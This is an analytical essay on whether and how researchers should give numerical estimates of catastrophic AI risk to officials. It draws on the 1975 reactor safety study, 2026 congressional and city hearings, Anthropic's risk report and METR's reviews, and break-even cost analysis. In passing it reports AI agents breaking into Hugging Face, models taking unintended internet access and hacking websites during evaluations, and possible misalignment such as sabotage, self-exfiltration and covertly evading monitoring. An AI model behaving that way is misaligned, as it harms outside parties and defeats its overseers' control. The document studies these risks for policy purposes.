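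The reviewers nevertheless called the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more. One of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted that it could show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than the operating record alone could establish. When the study came out, US reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. With 95% confidence, that record rules out only chances above about one in 67 per reactor per year. The study's estimate of one in 20,000 is about 300 times lower, so most of the reassurance came from the model.

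Lewis and his colleagues criticized the executive summary most harshly, calling it "a poor description of the contents of the report" and writing that it had lent itself to misuse. On January 18, 1979, the NRC accepted these findings in a policy statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable, but it also supported wider use of the method.

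The NRC told staff that they could use the study's probabilities to compare one design or requirement with another, as long as they considered the criticisms, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision. This distinction is useful for AI as well. An error that affects two designs equally will often cancel out when they are compared, but it remains in the estimate of total risk. The NRC also told staff to send out the study only with the review and the policy statement attached, so that nobody would receive the figures without the criticism.

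Journalists and campaigners simplified the withdrawal much as others had simplified the study. The Washington Post's headline was "'75 Report on Reactor Safety Is Called Unreliable by NRC". Henry Kendall, a physicist who had helped found the Union of Concerned Scientists, said the industry's claim that reactors were proven safe had been "demolished". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) insisted, in reply to a letter that January, that it had not withdrawn support for the study. John Taylor of Westinghouse, which built reactors, said the same on television.

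Taylor left out that the NRC had stopped trusting the overall risk figure. Kendall could fairly say that the proof of safety was gone. But he also wanted every operating reactor re-examined, which Lewis did not think the review justified. Asked whether nuclear power was less safe than people had thought, Lewis said it wasn't, but that "we're not as clear" about its safety. Either side can easily quote a finding of greater uncertainty as a victory, so a researcher who revises an estimate should say plainly whether the central figure has changed or only the range.

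### What survived

The withdrawal discouraged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysts. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by Wellock for the commission, quotes a later senior official's recollection that the withdrawal "had a chilling effect on the staff". Less than ten weeks after the withdrawal, on March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators misread their instruments and shut off pumps they needed.

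Rasmussen's team had not foreseen that exact sequence, but it had identified small leaks and operator error as major sources of risk. Six months before the Three Mile Island accident, the Lewis review had criticised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for paying too little attention to both. Official inquiries after the accident called for more risk assessment. The commission's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) set out a general policy in favour of the method, and guides for using it in individual decisions followed in 1998 and 2004.

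Wellock and Bartel both wrote for the NRC, so their accounts are partly an agency's history of its own success. Robert Budnitz, a reviewer who has since called the study's accident frequencies "more or less right", went on to run the NRC's research office. A German study of one plant also provides some independent support, since it used similar techniques and got similar results. The NRC's own 1990 study of five plants, which had 15 more years of data, found them somewhat safer than Rasmussen had.

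The analysis of how reactors fail lasted because engineers could keep improving it with records from working plants. The meteor comparison did not achieve its purpose, since public support for nuclear power fell throughout the 1970s. AI researchers have few comparable records outside areas such as cyberattacks. They can still publish the steps behind an estimate, so that officials who reject the total can keep the parts that are sound.

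### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after four months, and wrote on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of 2030. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at the company, publicly agreed and put the chance above 10%. Another colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction could happen in the next few years.

Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that within three days dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. They wanted very different things. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill requiring a "kill switch" in AI systems, while Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who had introduced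 the kill-switch bill with Lieu, asked for caution because "we need AI to flourish".

Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed no sign of urgency. The House had only four working days left before the November election, and the Speaker planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres. President Trump called the fears a hoax. At the end of September, he signed an agreement with AI companies on voluntary steps.

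Some Democrats were unmoved too. The senior Democrat on one committee, speaking anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and told Solender that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility. But the lawmaker supported a special committee on AI, partly because it would save staff the work of learning the subject. An official can reject a forecast and still back a measure that the forecaster would welcome. One person's remark can't show how common this reaction is, but it is a reason to offer evidence and a concrete proposal that don't depend on accepting the number.

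It is hard to say how much the numbers contributed to any of this. Coxon's first warning contained no percentage. It came with a resignation and support from serving colleagues, two months before an election, and Congress already knew about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. Days later the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk, agreed that development should slow down. Solender's report on the reaction in Congress quotes no member citing a probability, although Ro Khanna did cite 10% elsewhere. The same warning from Coxon, at the same time but without Hubinger's figure, might have had much the same effect.

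The reactor case has a similar problem, because Three Mile Island followed the NRC's withdrawal so closely that nobody can separate their effects on public opinion. Both cases are also famous because they caused a dispute, and officials may have used many other estimates sensibly without attracting attention. The record is much better evidence of how people misquote figures, since we can compare the original words with the later versions.

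### The question in New York

At the New York City Council's hearing on October 5, Speaker Julie Menin asked each company representative to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI answered "I don't know" and added that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was remotely acceptable. Dwyer said companies should not train a model without an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Dwyer repeated that the percentage didn't matter and said that the commitment to safety did.

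Dwyer's reply contains a reasonable argument that if a 1% chance of catastrophe is already enough to forbid training a model, learning that the chance is 20% doesn't change that decision. But the council was considering measures with different costs, including third-party approval of AI systems used in the city, and a rule that removes a fixed share of the risk is worth twenty times as much at 20% as at 1%.

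OpenAI trains frontier models, so by Dwyer's standard it must believe it has an extremely strong case for controlling them. Menin could have followed up by asking how small the remaining chance of failure has to be before OpenAI goes ahead, and how the company knows its current models meet that limit. A witness who rejects the question about worst-case risk should be ready to answer these follow-ups.

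Later accounts may also leave out a researcher's reason for declining to give an estimate. The summary at the top of Stan's report states that company staff could not put a number on the risk, but omits Dwyer's argument that the number was irrelevant. A researcher in the same position could begin with the published range of estimates and explain which of the council's choices would change between the lowest and highest figures. The researcher could still say that they have no estimate of their own.

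The former insiders who did state odds were not much better protected. One headline dropped the condition from Coxon's "more likely than not", and press reports gave no date for the takeover that Turner put at "roughly one in three". Gioino and Stan both gave far more space to Turner's account of trying to stop Google's contract with the Pentagon than to his figure. A witness who wants a council to consider both a forecast and a complaint about a former employer is safer submitting the forecast separately in writing.

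Menin had called the hearing to examine the council's existing package of ten bills, which were still proposals when the witnesses spoke. Company representatives were open to some of the ideas, and Logan Graham of Anthropic said that the company welcomed "smart regulation". SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, ignored a subpoena to attend, and Menin planned to take it to court. For the council, getting companies to answer questions was a more immediate problem than the difference between estimates of 10% and one in three.

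### How a definition gets lost

On September 9, the day after Coxon's warning, Axios published Scribner's article on how AI could kill everyone. It included a bar chart from the Delphi study of 272 experts, showing a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from "dangerous AI capabilities", 21% from weapons and cyberattacks, and 12.8% from false information. The chart directly followed a description of biological weapons and rogue AI systems.

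The percentages and the label "catastrophic harm" were accurate, but the study also counted large financial losses as catastrophic, even if nobody died. A reader of an article about human extinction could easily mistake 21.5% for the chance of being killed within a few years. The chart's bar for false information should make a careful reader suspicious, because it is hard to see how false information alone would kill everyone. The date in the image's file name suggests that Axios made the chart in July, before the September warnings it later appeared alongside.

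This happened without anyone changing a number, because the study's team had used an ordinary word for a category with a technical definition, and the word also fitted the new article. A longer label such as "over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society" is clumsy, but it would have been hard to put under that headline without someone noticing the mismatch.

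Scribner and Solender also changed the period. Coxon had warned of something that could happen "by the end of the decade", about four years away, but both summarised the warnings as being about "the next decade", which more than doubles the time. Scribner also wrote that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of extinction, which could mean one in a billion, when Hubinger had said more than 10%.

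Lists of p(doom) values also lose definitions, by putting answers to different questions side by side. Scribner's list gives 99.99% for the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% for Musk, 10% to 25% for Dario Amodei and 10% to 20% for Geoffrey Hinton. Amodei's range is for "a catastrophic outcome". Scribner warns that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. The list doesn't show which meaning each person used or what period each estimate covers.

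Someone who ignored the warning and averaged the four, using the middle of each range, would get 38%. Yampolskiy's answer pulls that average up to nearly twice Musk's figure and more than twice the middle of Hinton's range. The median would be about 19%. Neither number would estimate the probability of any particular event. Both would also leave out the list's most prominent sceptic, the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who gave no percentage and said only that doom was much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

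In August 2026 Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates the probability of an AI catastrophe is "really just making a wild guess" and reporting a gut feeling. Opponents of regulation can quote that remark against every number on the list, and supporters can quote Hinton's own estimate of 10% to 20% without mentioning the remark. Scribner printed both the estimate and the remark. The remark is a good reason to keep Hinton's figure out of a cost-benefit calculation, but it doesn't make the figure meaningless, since someone with his knowledge of the technology could have had a gut feeling as low as one in a million.

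### Whether AI companies gain from alarming figures

Critics also dismiss estimates by pointing to who might profit from them. In *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, Ahmed (2026) accuses AI firms of using unproven extinction warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals while seeking more influence over regulation. The charge is plausible for some rules, because a large company can afford audits and licences that a new competitor can't. Warning that a product might end the world also makes it sound very powerful.

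The accusation that people warn of catastrophe to help AI companies is a poor fit for some of those who gave the warnings. Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic when he left, and Turner had resigned from Google DeepMind in June over the Pentagon contract. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, so his interests are less clear. The company staff in New York declined to give a figure, though they had the most obvious reason to promote an alarming one if it helped their employers. But a company can benefit from a warning whatever the motives of the person who gave it, so the loss of Coxon's equity doesn't settle whether a particular rule would favour Anthropic.

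An official can check who would gain from each proposed rule. The pause that Sanders proposed would fall most heavily on the companies training the largest models. Those companies could bear a licence with a high fixed cost more easily than small ones could. If a researcher's employer would gain from the rule that an estimate supports, the official has grounds to seek a second opinion, though the estimate could still be right.

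The sponsor's influence on the reactor study was clearest in the summary, where a commissioner's idea for persuading the public determined which results people saw first. Kendall said on television that the AEC "very badly needed" a report showing reactors to be safe, and got one, though he did not accuse Rasmussen of dishonesty. Yet the study's estimate of the probability of a core melt was far higher than the AEC had expected. A researcher should therefore disclose any shares, funding or employment alongside the estimate, and should not let a sponsor choose the comparison that introduces it.

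## Answering in words alone

A researcher who suspects that regulators or journalists would distort a figure can describe the danger in words instead. In May 2023, for example, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

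### What the sentence could do

Signatories didn't have to agree on a probability. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both think the risk deserved more attention from governments. The organisers wanted to show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously, and a list of names did that better than an average of their estimates would have.

The sentence was also hard to misquote, because it had no range, date or condition to leave out. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it in full in her annual address to the European Parliament that September.

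The statement contains no word for likelihood, so the signatories claimed only a view about priorities, which they could defend. A hasty reader might still conclude that AI is as likely as nuclear war to cause a disaster. An official who accepted every word would not know whether to fund research, require tests or stop companies from training larger models.

A longer verbal answer can help with that, because it has room for evidence. The president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, testified before a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026. Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, told the senators that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed from AI systems. The written testimony covers the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, similar patterns across the industry, and ways to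 anticipate the next incident. Unlike a bare "4%", an account like that lets a senator check the details against company records and ask what would have stopped the attack.

Words also give opponents no figure to attack, but opponents can still dismiss the warning. Jacob Coxon's first warning contained no percentage, and critics dismissed it anyway. A researcher who answers in words doesn't have to explain why the figure is 4% and not 3%. But if an agency relied on the answer to justify an expensive rule, the agency would still have to explain why reducing the danger was worth the money.

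A less respectable reason to prefer words is that a vague speaker is rarely proved wrong. In a 1990 study, the psychologists Ido Erev and Brent Cohen found that people tend to prefer giving probabilities in words and receiving them in numbers. A researcher's comfort with answering in words is therefore a poor guide to whether the answer will help the official.

### How far apart readers are

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped lead their office, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a senior State Department official later asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

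Kent then asked the other members of his board, who had all approved the wording. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. They had not noticed this disagreement about the danger while they were settling on a phrase.

Kent's story is one anecdote, but experiments have since found the same problem on a larger scale. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments, officially defines its probability terms, with "very likely" meaning a chance of at least 90%. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers thirteen sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability each one conveyed. Some volunteers could consult the panel's table of definitions, and others saw the numerical range printed inside each sentence.

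Readers took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the panel intended and "very unlikely" to mean a higher one, and having the table in front of them did little to correct this. Their interpretations also varied with their politics and their beliefs about climate change. This is a particular worry for AI, because officials already hold strong views about it.

A reader who takes "very likely" as 70%, when the panel means at least 90%, puts the chance of the event not happening at 30%, three times the most the panel meant to allow. The error would be worse for a regulator at the low end of the scale. If a researcher means 1% by "very unlikely" and an official hears 20%, the official will calculate an expected loss twenty times too high.

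When the range was printed beside the word, readers' answers moved closer to the official meanings and readers distinguished better between the terms, whatever their politics. Budescu and colleagues (2014) found the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages. But many answers still fell outside the printed range. By 2021 Budescu was arguing, with David Mandel and Thomas Wallsten, that attaching ranges to words is unlikely to work well and that organisations should give the numbers themselves.

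These readers were mostly members of the public, but an agency analyst would probably look up a definition. The 2023 statement avoids the problem because it contains no likelihood word to misread. A researcher who writes "unlikely" or "low" is giving a probability, but each reader has to decide what number the word means.

### The climate panel's two scales

The IPCC's method falls between words and numbers. Its authors rate how likely something is on one scale and how well founded the finding is on another. Under guidance that Michael Mastrandrea and colleagues wrote in 2010, they first consider the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and how far different lines of it agree. They use these to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. They add a term from the likelihood scale only if they can justify a probability.

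Applied to AI, the likelihood scale would sort some of the published estimates like this:

| Term | Official meaning | An AI estimate in that range |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | |
| Very likely | 90–100% | |
| Likely | 66–100% | |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Turner's "roughly one in three" for a takeover, on the boundary |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | The Delphi panel's 21.5% for catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities by 2030 |
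| Very unlikely | 0–10% | AI experts' 3% for extinction by 2100 |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100 |

The scale suits findings about rainfall better than those about disasters. An official told that human extinction is "very unlikely" would probably relax, even though the term can mean a 3% chance, which is enormous by the standards of any other regulated risk. The bottom term is also too wide. It covers both 0.9% and one in a million, and a rule could be well worth its cost at the first probability but not at the second.

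The confidence scale transfers to AI much better. The guidance tells authors to report findings of low or very low confidence only in areas of major concern, and to explain why they are doing so. Most of what anyone knows about AI catastrophe fits both conditions, since confidence is low and the concern is major. The panel faced a similar danger in 2021. It judged that if emissions stayed very high, the sea would likely rise by 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. It added, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, because scientists do not understand ice sheets well enough.

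A city planning a sea wall can use the panel's statement. The panel gave a number for the size of the bad outcome but no probability, and it identified the gap in knowledge that kept it from giving one. An AI researcher could likewise say how many people a given failure might kill, state that current tests can't rule it out, and explain what those tests miss.

### Two official assessments

Governments have already commissioned assessments that answer in words alone. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report summarises the evidence and makes no policy recommendations.

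The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess, so governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. The executive summary calls three paths plausible for AI progress up to 2030 (a slowdown, the current pace, or a dramatic acceleration) but gives no odds for any of them. The first edition, published in January 2025, recorded that some experts thought loss of control implausible and others thought it likely, but it gave no probability of its own.

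The AI report may also have left the number out because its contributors disagreed about it. Hinton, who puts the danger at 10% to 20%, and Arvind Narayanan, who thinks policymakers should ignore such figures, were both senior advisers. Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor was in the writing group. They could not have agreed on a percentage, but they could all work on a description of what AI systems can do and what tests have found. Kent's board shows the danger of this kind of agreement, though the AI report is more open about it because it states where experts differ.

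The 2026 edition does use forecasts, drawing on research by the Forecasting Research Institute and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to give policymakers more specific scenarios. The authors hope institutions will respond to AI risks "in proportion to their severity and likelihood", but an official who wants to do that for loss of control still has to supply their own estimate of the likelihood.

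In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, Congress asked for an assessment of the worst threats over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of each threat's probability and consequences where these were feasible and credible. The research organisation RAND carried it out. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, by Henry Willis, Anu Narayanan and colleagues (2024), covers asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, severe climate change and AI.

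RAND had records of past eruptions and impacts but none of past AI catastrophes, and it described the likelihood of an AI catastrophe in words, as deeply uncertain. It also treated AI largely as something that could make other catastrophes, including nuclear war and pandemics, worse or more likely. On that view, a separate probability for AI would be hard to define, because a pandemic that someone started with an AI system's help would count as both an AI catastrophe and a pandemic.

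RAND complied with the law, which required only credible estimates, but its choice makes the six threats difficult to compare. An emergency planner can weigh a frequency for supereruptions against the cost of preparing for one, but for AI has only a warning about uncertainty, which could justify spending almost nothing or a great deal. RAND could have given the planner more information, without claiming more knowledge, by reporting the range of published estimates and stating that it endorsed none of them.

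### What "low" meant in Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) gave its main finding in one word, rating the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low". The report assessed the danger from the company's models as of July 15, including Model 2, a powerful model used only internally. A model is misaligned, roughly, if it works towards ends its developer would reject. In the part on misalignment, Anthropic considered whether such a model might, for instance, sabotage safety research, copy itself out of the company's control or corrupt decisions inside a government.

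In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company later raised its rating from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. A reader can tell that the risk rose, or that Anthropic became less sure of it, but not whether the risk doubled or grew tenfold.

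The argument behind the word has the form of a calculation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through it claim by claim. Anthropic divides misalignment into a kind it already knows about, an unknown kind that would appear across many situations, and an unknown kind that would appear only in special circumstances. For each of them:

expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm that nothing prevents

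Anthropic then estimates these terms in words. It calls severe misalignment that is widespread and unknown "very unlikely", and says catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

Suppose one reader takes these to mean a 1% chance of such misalignment and an 80% chance that something stops it. If misalignment always led to catastrophe unless stopped, the chance of catastrophe would be 1% × 20%, or 0.2%. A second reader who takes them to mean 10% and 55% gets 10% × 45%, or 4.5%, which is more than 22 times as high. Both readings are reasonable, and 1% and 10% both fit the IPCC's definition of "very unlikely". Each step expressed in words adds ambiguity, and multiplying the steps compounds it.

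By Anthropic's own reasoning, the claims imply a "very low" risk, but the company chose "low" as its final rating because it had become less certain. Mowshowitz thinks this was right. Doubt about an argument can raise the probability. If Anthropic were 90% sure that the chance was 0.1%, but thought there was a 10% chance that its analysis was wrong and the true figure was 5%, the average would be about 0.6%, six times the original figure. But the single word "low" then covers both how large the risk seems and how far anyone should trust the assessment, which the climate panel would have reported on separate scales.

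METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

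Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

Numerical estimates would have shown how much the risk had grown since 2025, and whether Anthropic and METR meant the same thing by "low" or, like the members of Kent's board, were using one phrase for different odds. They would also have allowed comparison between companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If each of the four told a regulator that its risk was "low", the regulator could not rank them without knowing which probabilities each company counted as low.

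If Anthropic and METR had both written 0.5%, an official might have taken this as independent confirmation and overlooked the most useful part of the review, their reasons for thinking the risk was low. If the risk is low because a model can't do much harm, it will rise as models improve, perhaps with the next one, but it might stay low for longer if monitoring is keeping it low. An official deciding how closely to watch the next model needs to know which explanation is right.

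A calculated figure would also have hidden how much depends on one assumption. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to covertly evade the checks it relies on. The company admits that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. This is the same common-cause problem as in the reactor study. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice trouble, pointing out that its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, and hacked real websites in three incidents, before a later review revealed this.

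METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. An official who received only a probability of catastrophe, in words or figures, would have missed the second finding, which is the one that calls for action.

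Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, thinks the problem arises before anyone chooses between words and figures. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) observes that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify, and that the science of loss of control is at an early stage. A percentage from Anthropic would have been easier to compare and to hold the company to, but METR would have had the same evidence for judging whether it was true.

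The best version of the report would probably have kept its verbal argument and put a wide numerical range beside each likelihood word. Readers could then have seen which steps contributed most to the total, and METR could have said which steps it disputed.

### When words are enough

A legislator deciding whether to hold hearings, set up a committee or commission a study needs a reason to think the subject is serious, and rarely needs to know whether the risk is 2% or 10%. The 2023 statement suited that purpose. A clear account of how things could go wrong is likely to help the legislator more than a percentage, which may start an argument about the number.

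Describing the risk in words is also enough to support most rules that require companies to test models or report incidents. These rules are meant to collect evidence that nobody has yet, so it would be odd to demand a firm probability before adopting them. They tend to cost a company less than restrictions on what it may build. California's SB 53 imposes duties of this kind without setting a percentage. An official considering such a rule mainly needs to hear what a test might reveal and what someone would do with the result.

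Companies have also acted on findings expressed in words. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards when they could not rule out, after testing, that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The developers did not need to agree on the chance of an attack, because the possible harm was enormous and they gave up far less by adding safeguards than they would have by withholding the models.

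A third group of rules can be justified without counting catastrophe. Requiring AI agents to be contained during tests protects ordinary businesses from break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, and securing a model against theft protects its owner's investment. If those benefits cover the cost, a researcher can mention the catastrophic risk in a sentence as a further reason, and no one has to settle how large that risk is.

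Words alone don't work for an expensive rule such as a long pause in training. Two officials can both accept that AI "could" kill millions of people, or that the risk is "low", and still disagree about whether to require the pause. With only a verbal answer, they could not tell whether they disagree about the danger, how much the pause would reduce it, or how much money that reduction is worth.

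## Giving a break-even threshold instead of a probability

Officials who disagree about an expensive rule can often find out where they differ by asking how large the risk would have to be to justify the rule's cost. A researcher can help them calculate this threshold without saying how large the risk is. The calculation requires the rule's cost, the size of the loss and, for some purposes, a judgment about how much of the risk the rule would remove.

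### The formulas

Let *C* be the rule's cost per year in dollars. The rule's benefit is still (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*, with *p*₀ and *p*₁ the chances of the catastrophe without and with the rule and *L* the loss, but both chances now refer to a single year. The benefit equals the cost when:

*p*₀ − *p*₁ = *C* / *L*

This is the break-even risk reduction. Most published estimates are of the baseline, so it helps to have a threshold for that too. Let *e* be the share of the risk that the rule removes, between 0 and 1. The risk reduction is then *e* × *p*₀, and the rule breaks even when:

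*p*₀ = *C* / (*e* × *L*)

Suppose a rule costs $2 billion a year and removes a tenth of the risk (*e* = 0.1) of a catastrophe that would kill a million people. The current value of a statistical life in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million, which makes *L* $14.2 trillion. To break even, the rule has to lower the chance of the catastrophe by about 1 in 7,100 a year. Since it removes only a tenth of the risk, the baseline risk has to be ten times that, or about 1 in 710 a year, which is about 1.4% over ten years.

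If the catastrophe would instead cause $100 billion in damage and no deaths, the rule has to lower its yearly chance by 2 percentage points to break even, and the chance without the rule has to be at least 20% a year.

One official might put the chance of a million deaths at 1% a year and another at 10%. They don't need to agree on the number, because the rule's benefits exceed its costs at either estimate. A third official, who puts the chance at 1 in 10,000, should oppose the rule even if it would remove the risk entirely.

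The threshold also depends on whose deaths the agency counts. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States. If the million deaths were distributed in proportion to population and the agency counted only those in the United States, *L* would fall to about $590 billion and the necessary baseline would rise to about 3.4% a year.

### Official guidance and Sunstein's defence

Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, an agency should carry out a "threshold" or "break-even" analysis when unquantified effects are likely to be important. The agency calculates how small the unquantified benefits could be, or how large the unquantified costs, before the rule's net benefit falls to zero. OMB presents the result as an aid to decision-makers, not as a test that every rule must pass.

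The draft of the 2023 revision applied break-even analysis to catastrophes for which an agency can estimate how bad the event would be but not how much a rule would change its probability. Agencies had already used the method this way under the 2003 text, which is now in force again.

Sunstein (2014), a law professor who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, gives the fullest defence of the method in *The Limits of Quantification*. One of his examples is a property company that doesn't know what its new flats will rent for. It needs $800 a month to make a profit, and worse flats nearby rent for $900. The company can go ahead without a forecast because it knows the rent is unlikely to fall below $900.

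Sunstein therefore wants agencies to look first for a lower or upper bound on the benefits. If they can't find one, they should compare the benefit with something that already has an official value, such as a statistical life. If that fails, they should state what would have to be true for the rule to be worth its cost, which he calls a conditional justification. He admits that an agency that does this is following a hunch or choosing to be cautious, but others can see what it assumed and check those assumptions as evidence arrives. Since courts have given unquantified effects uneven weight, an agency has reason to provide at least a conditional justification.

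Sunstein's closest parallel to AI is a hypothetical rule against financial crises. Economists disagree about whether the rule would cost $300 million or $5 billion, and whether a crisis would cost $150 billion, $3 trillion or $51 trillion. To break even, the rule has to lower the chance of a crisis by 1 in 30 if we assume the highest cost for the rule and the smallest crisis, but only by 1 in 170,000 if we assume the lowest cost and the largest crisis.

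Sunstein grants that 1 in 30 seems high for a single rule, and that a useful break-even analysis may sometimes be impossible. He still rejects a presumption against regulating when the benefits could be very large, since people sensibly buy insurance without knowing the odds. Narayanan and Kapoor would disagree, because they put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom.

### Two homeland security rules

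The Department of Homeland Security has the same difficulty as an AI regulator, because major attacks are rare and depend on what people decide to do. Sunstein's appendix includes two of the department's proposals.

In 2011 the department proposed controls on sales of ammonium nitrate, the fertiliser used in the bomb that destroyed the Murrah federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. It valued the 168 deaths at $6 million each and added direct costs such as replacing the building, which brought the loss to about $1.35 billion. The controls would cost about $95.5 million a year, so they would break even if they prevented one such attack every 14.1 years.

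In 2013 the Coast Guard, part of the Department of Homeland Security, proposed electronic readers for transport workers' identity cards. The readers would cost $26.5 million a year, and the average attack they were meant to prevent would cost about $3.47 billion. They would break even if they stopped one attack every 130.9 years, which means lowering the yearly chance of an attack by about 0.8 percentage points.

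The ammonium nitrate threshold is harder to meet than it looks. Oklahoma City was the only attack of that kind and size in the United States in the 16 years before the proposal, so the controls would have had to prevent such attacks slightly more often than they had been happening. The rule could meet the threshold only if officials expected attacks to become more frequent or deadlier. They may have had good reason to expect that, but the threshold doesn't show whether they did. The port threshold is lower, but there is no similar record of attacks to compare it with.

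The value of a statistical life also affects the result. At today's $14.2 million, with the other figures unchanged, the ammonium nitrate controls would break even by preventing one attack about every 29 years.

In *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein, Farber (2014) doubts that agencies can find reliable upper and lower bounds on a risk. An agency uses break-even analysis because it can't estimate the risk, so Farber sees little reason to trust it to bound that risk. Officials have a poor record of imagining disasters. They failed to anticipate that terrorists would fly airliners into buildings or that a deep-water oil well could suffer a massive blowout.

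Farber also objects that a threshold encourages officials to think only about whether to adopt a rule, and not how strict to make it. To break even, the Justice Department's prison rape rule had to reduce the number of victims by 1,671 a year, less than 1% of the total. Several commenters on the proposal argued that a rule that passed so easily should be stricter. The department refused, for reasons that Farber finds dubious.

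An agency can answer this objection by calculating a threshold for each increase in strictness. Suppose a tougher version of the $2 billion AI rule costs $3 billion a year and removes 12% of the risk instead of 10%. Compared with no rule, it breaks even if the baseline risk is about 1 in 570. But the extra $1 billion removes only another 2% of the risk, so it is worth spending only if the baseline is above about 1 in 280. An official who puts the baseline at 1 in 400 should choose the $2 billion version.

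Revesz (2014), in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, welcomes break-even analysis as long as it doesn't divert attention and money from measuring benefits. That is a real danger with AI rules, because an agency satisfied with a threshold might never pay for a study of how often outside audits catch dangerous models.

### How much spending the usual values would justify

Others have instead assumed a level of risk and worked out how much would be worth spending to reduce it.

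In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) values a life at $10 million. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is therefore worth $100,000 to each person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. In his main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction, about ten years from now, and spending could remove at most half of that risk. Jones assumes that spending a whole year's national output would achieve half of that maximum reduction.

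Under these assumptions, the country should spend 15.8% of its output every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

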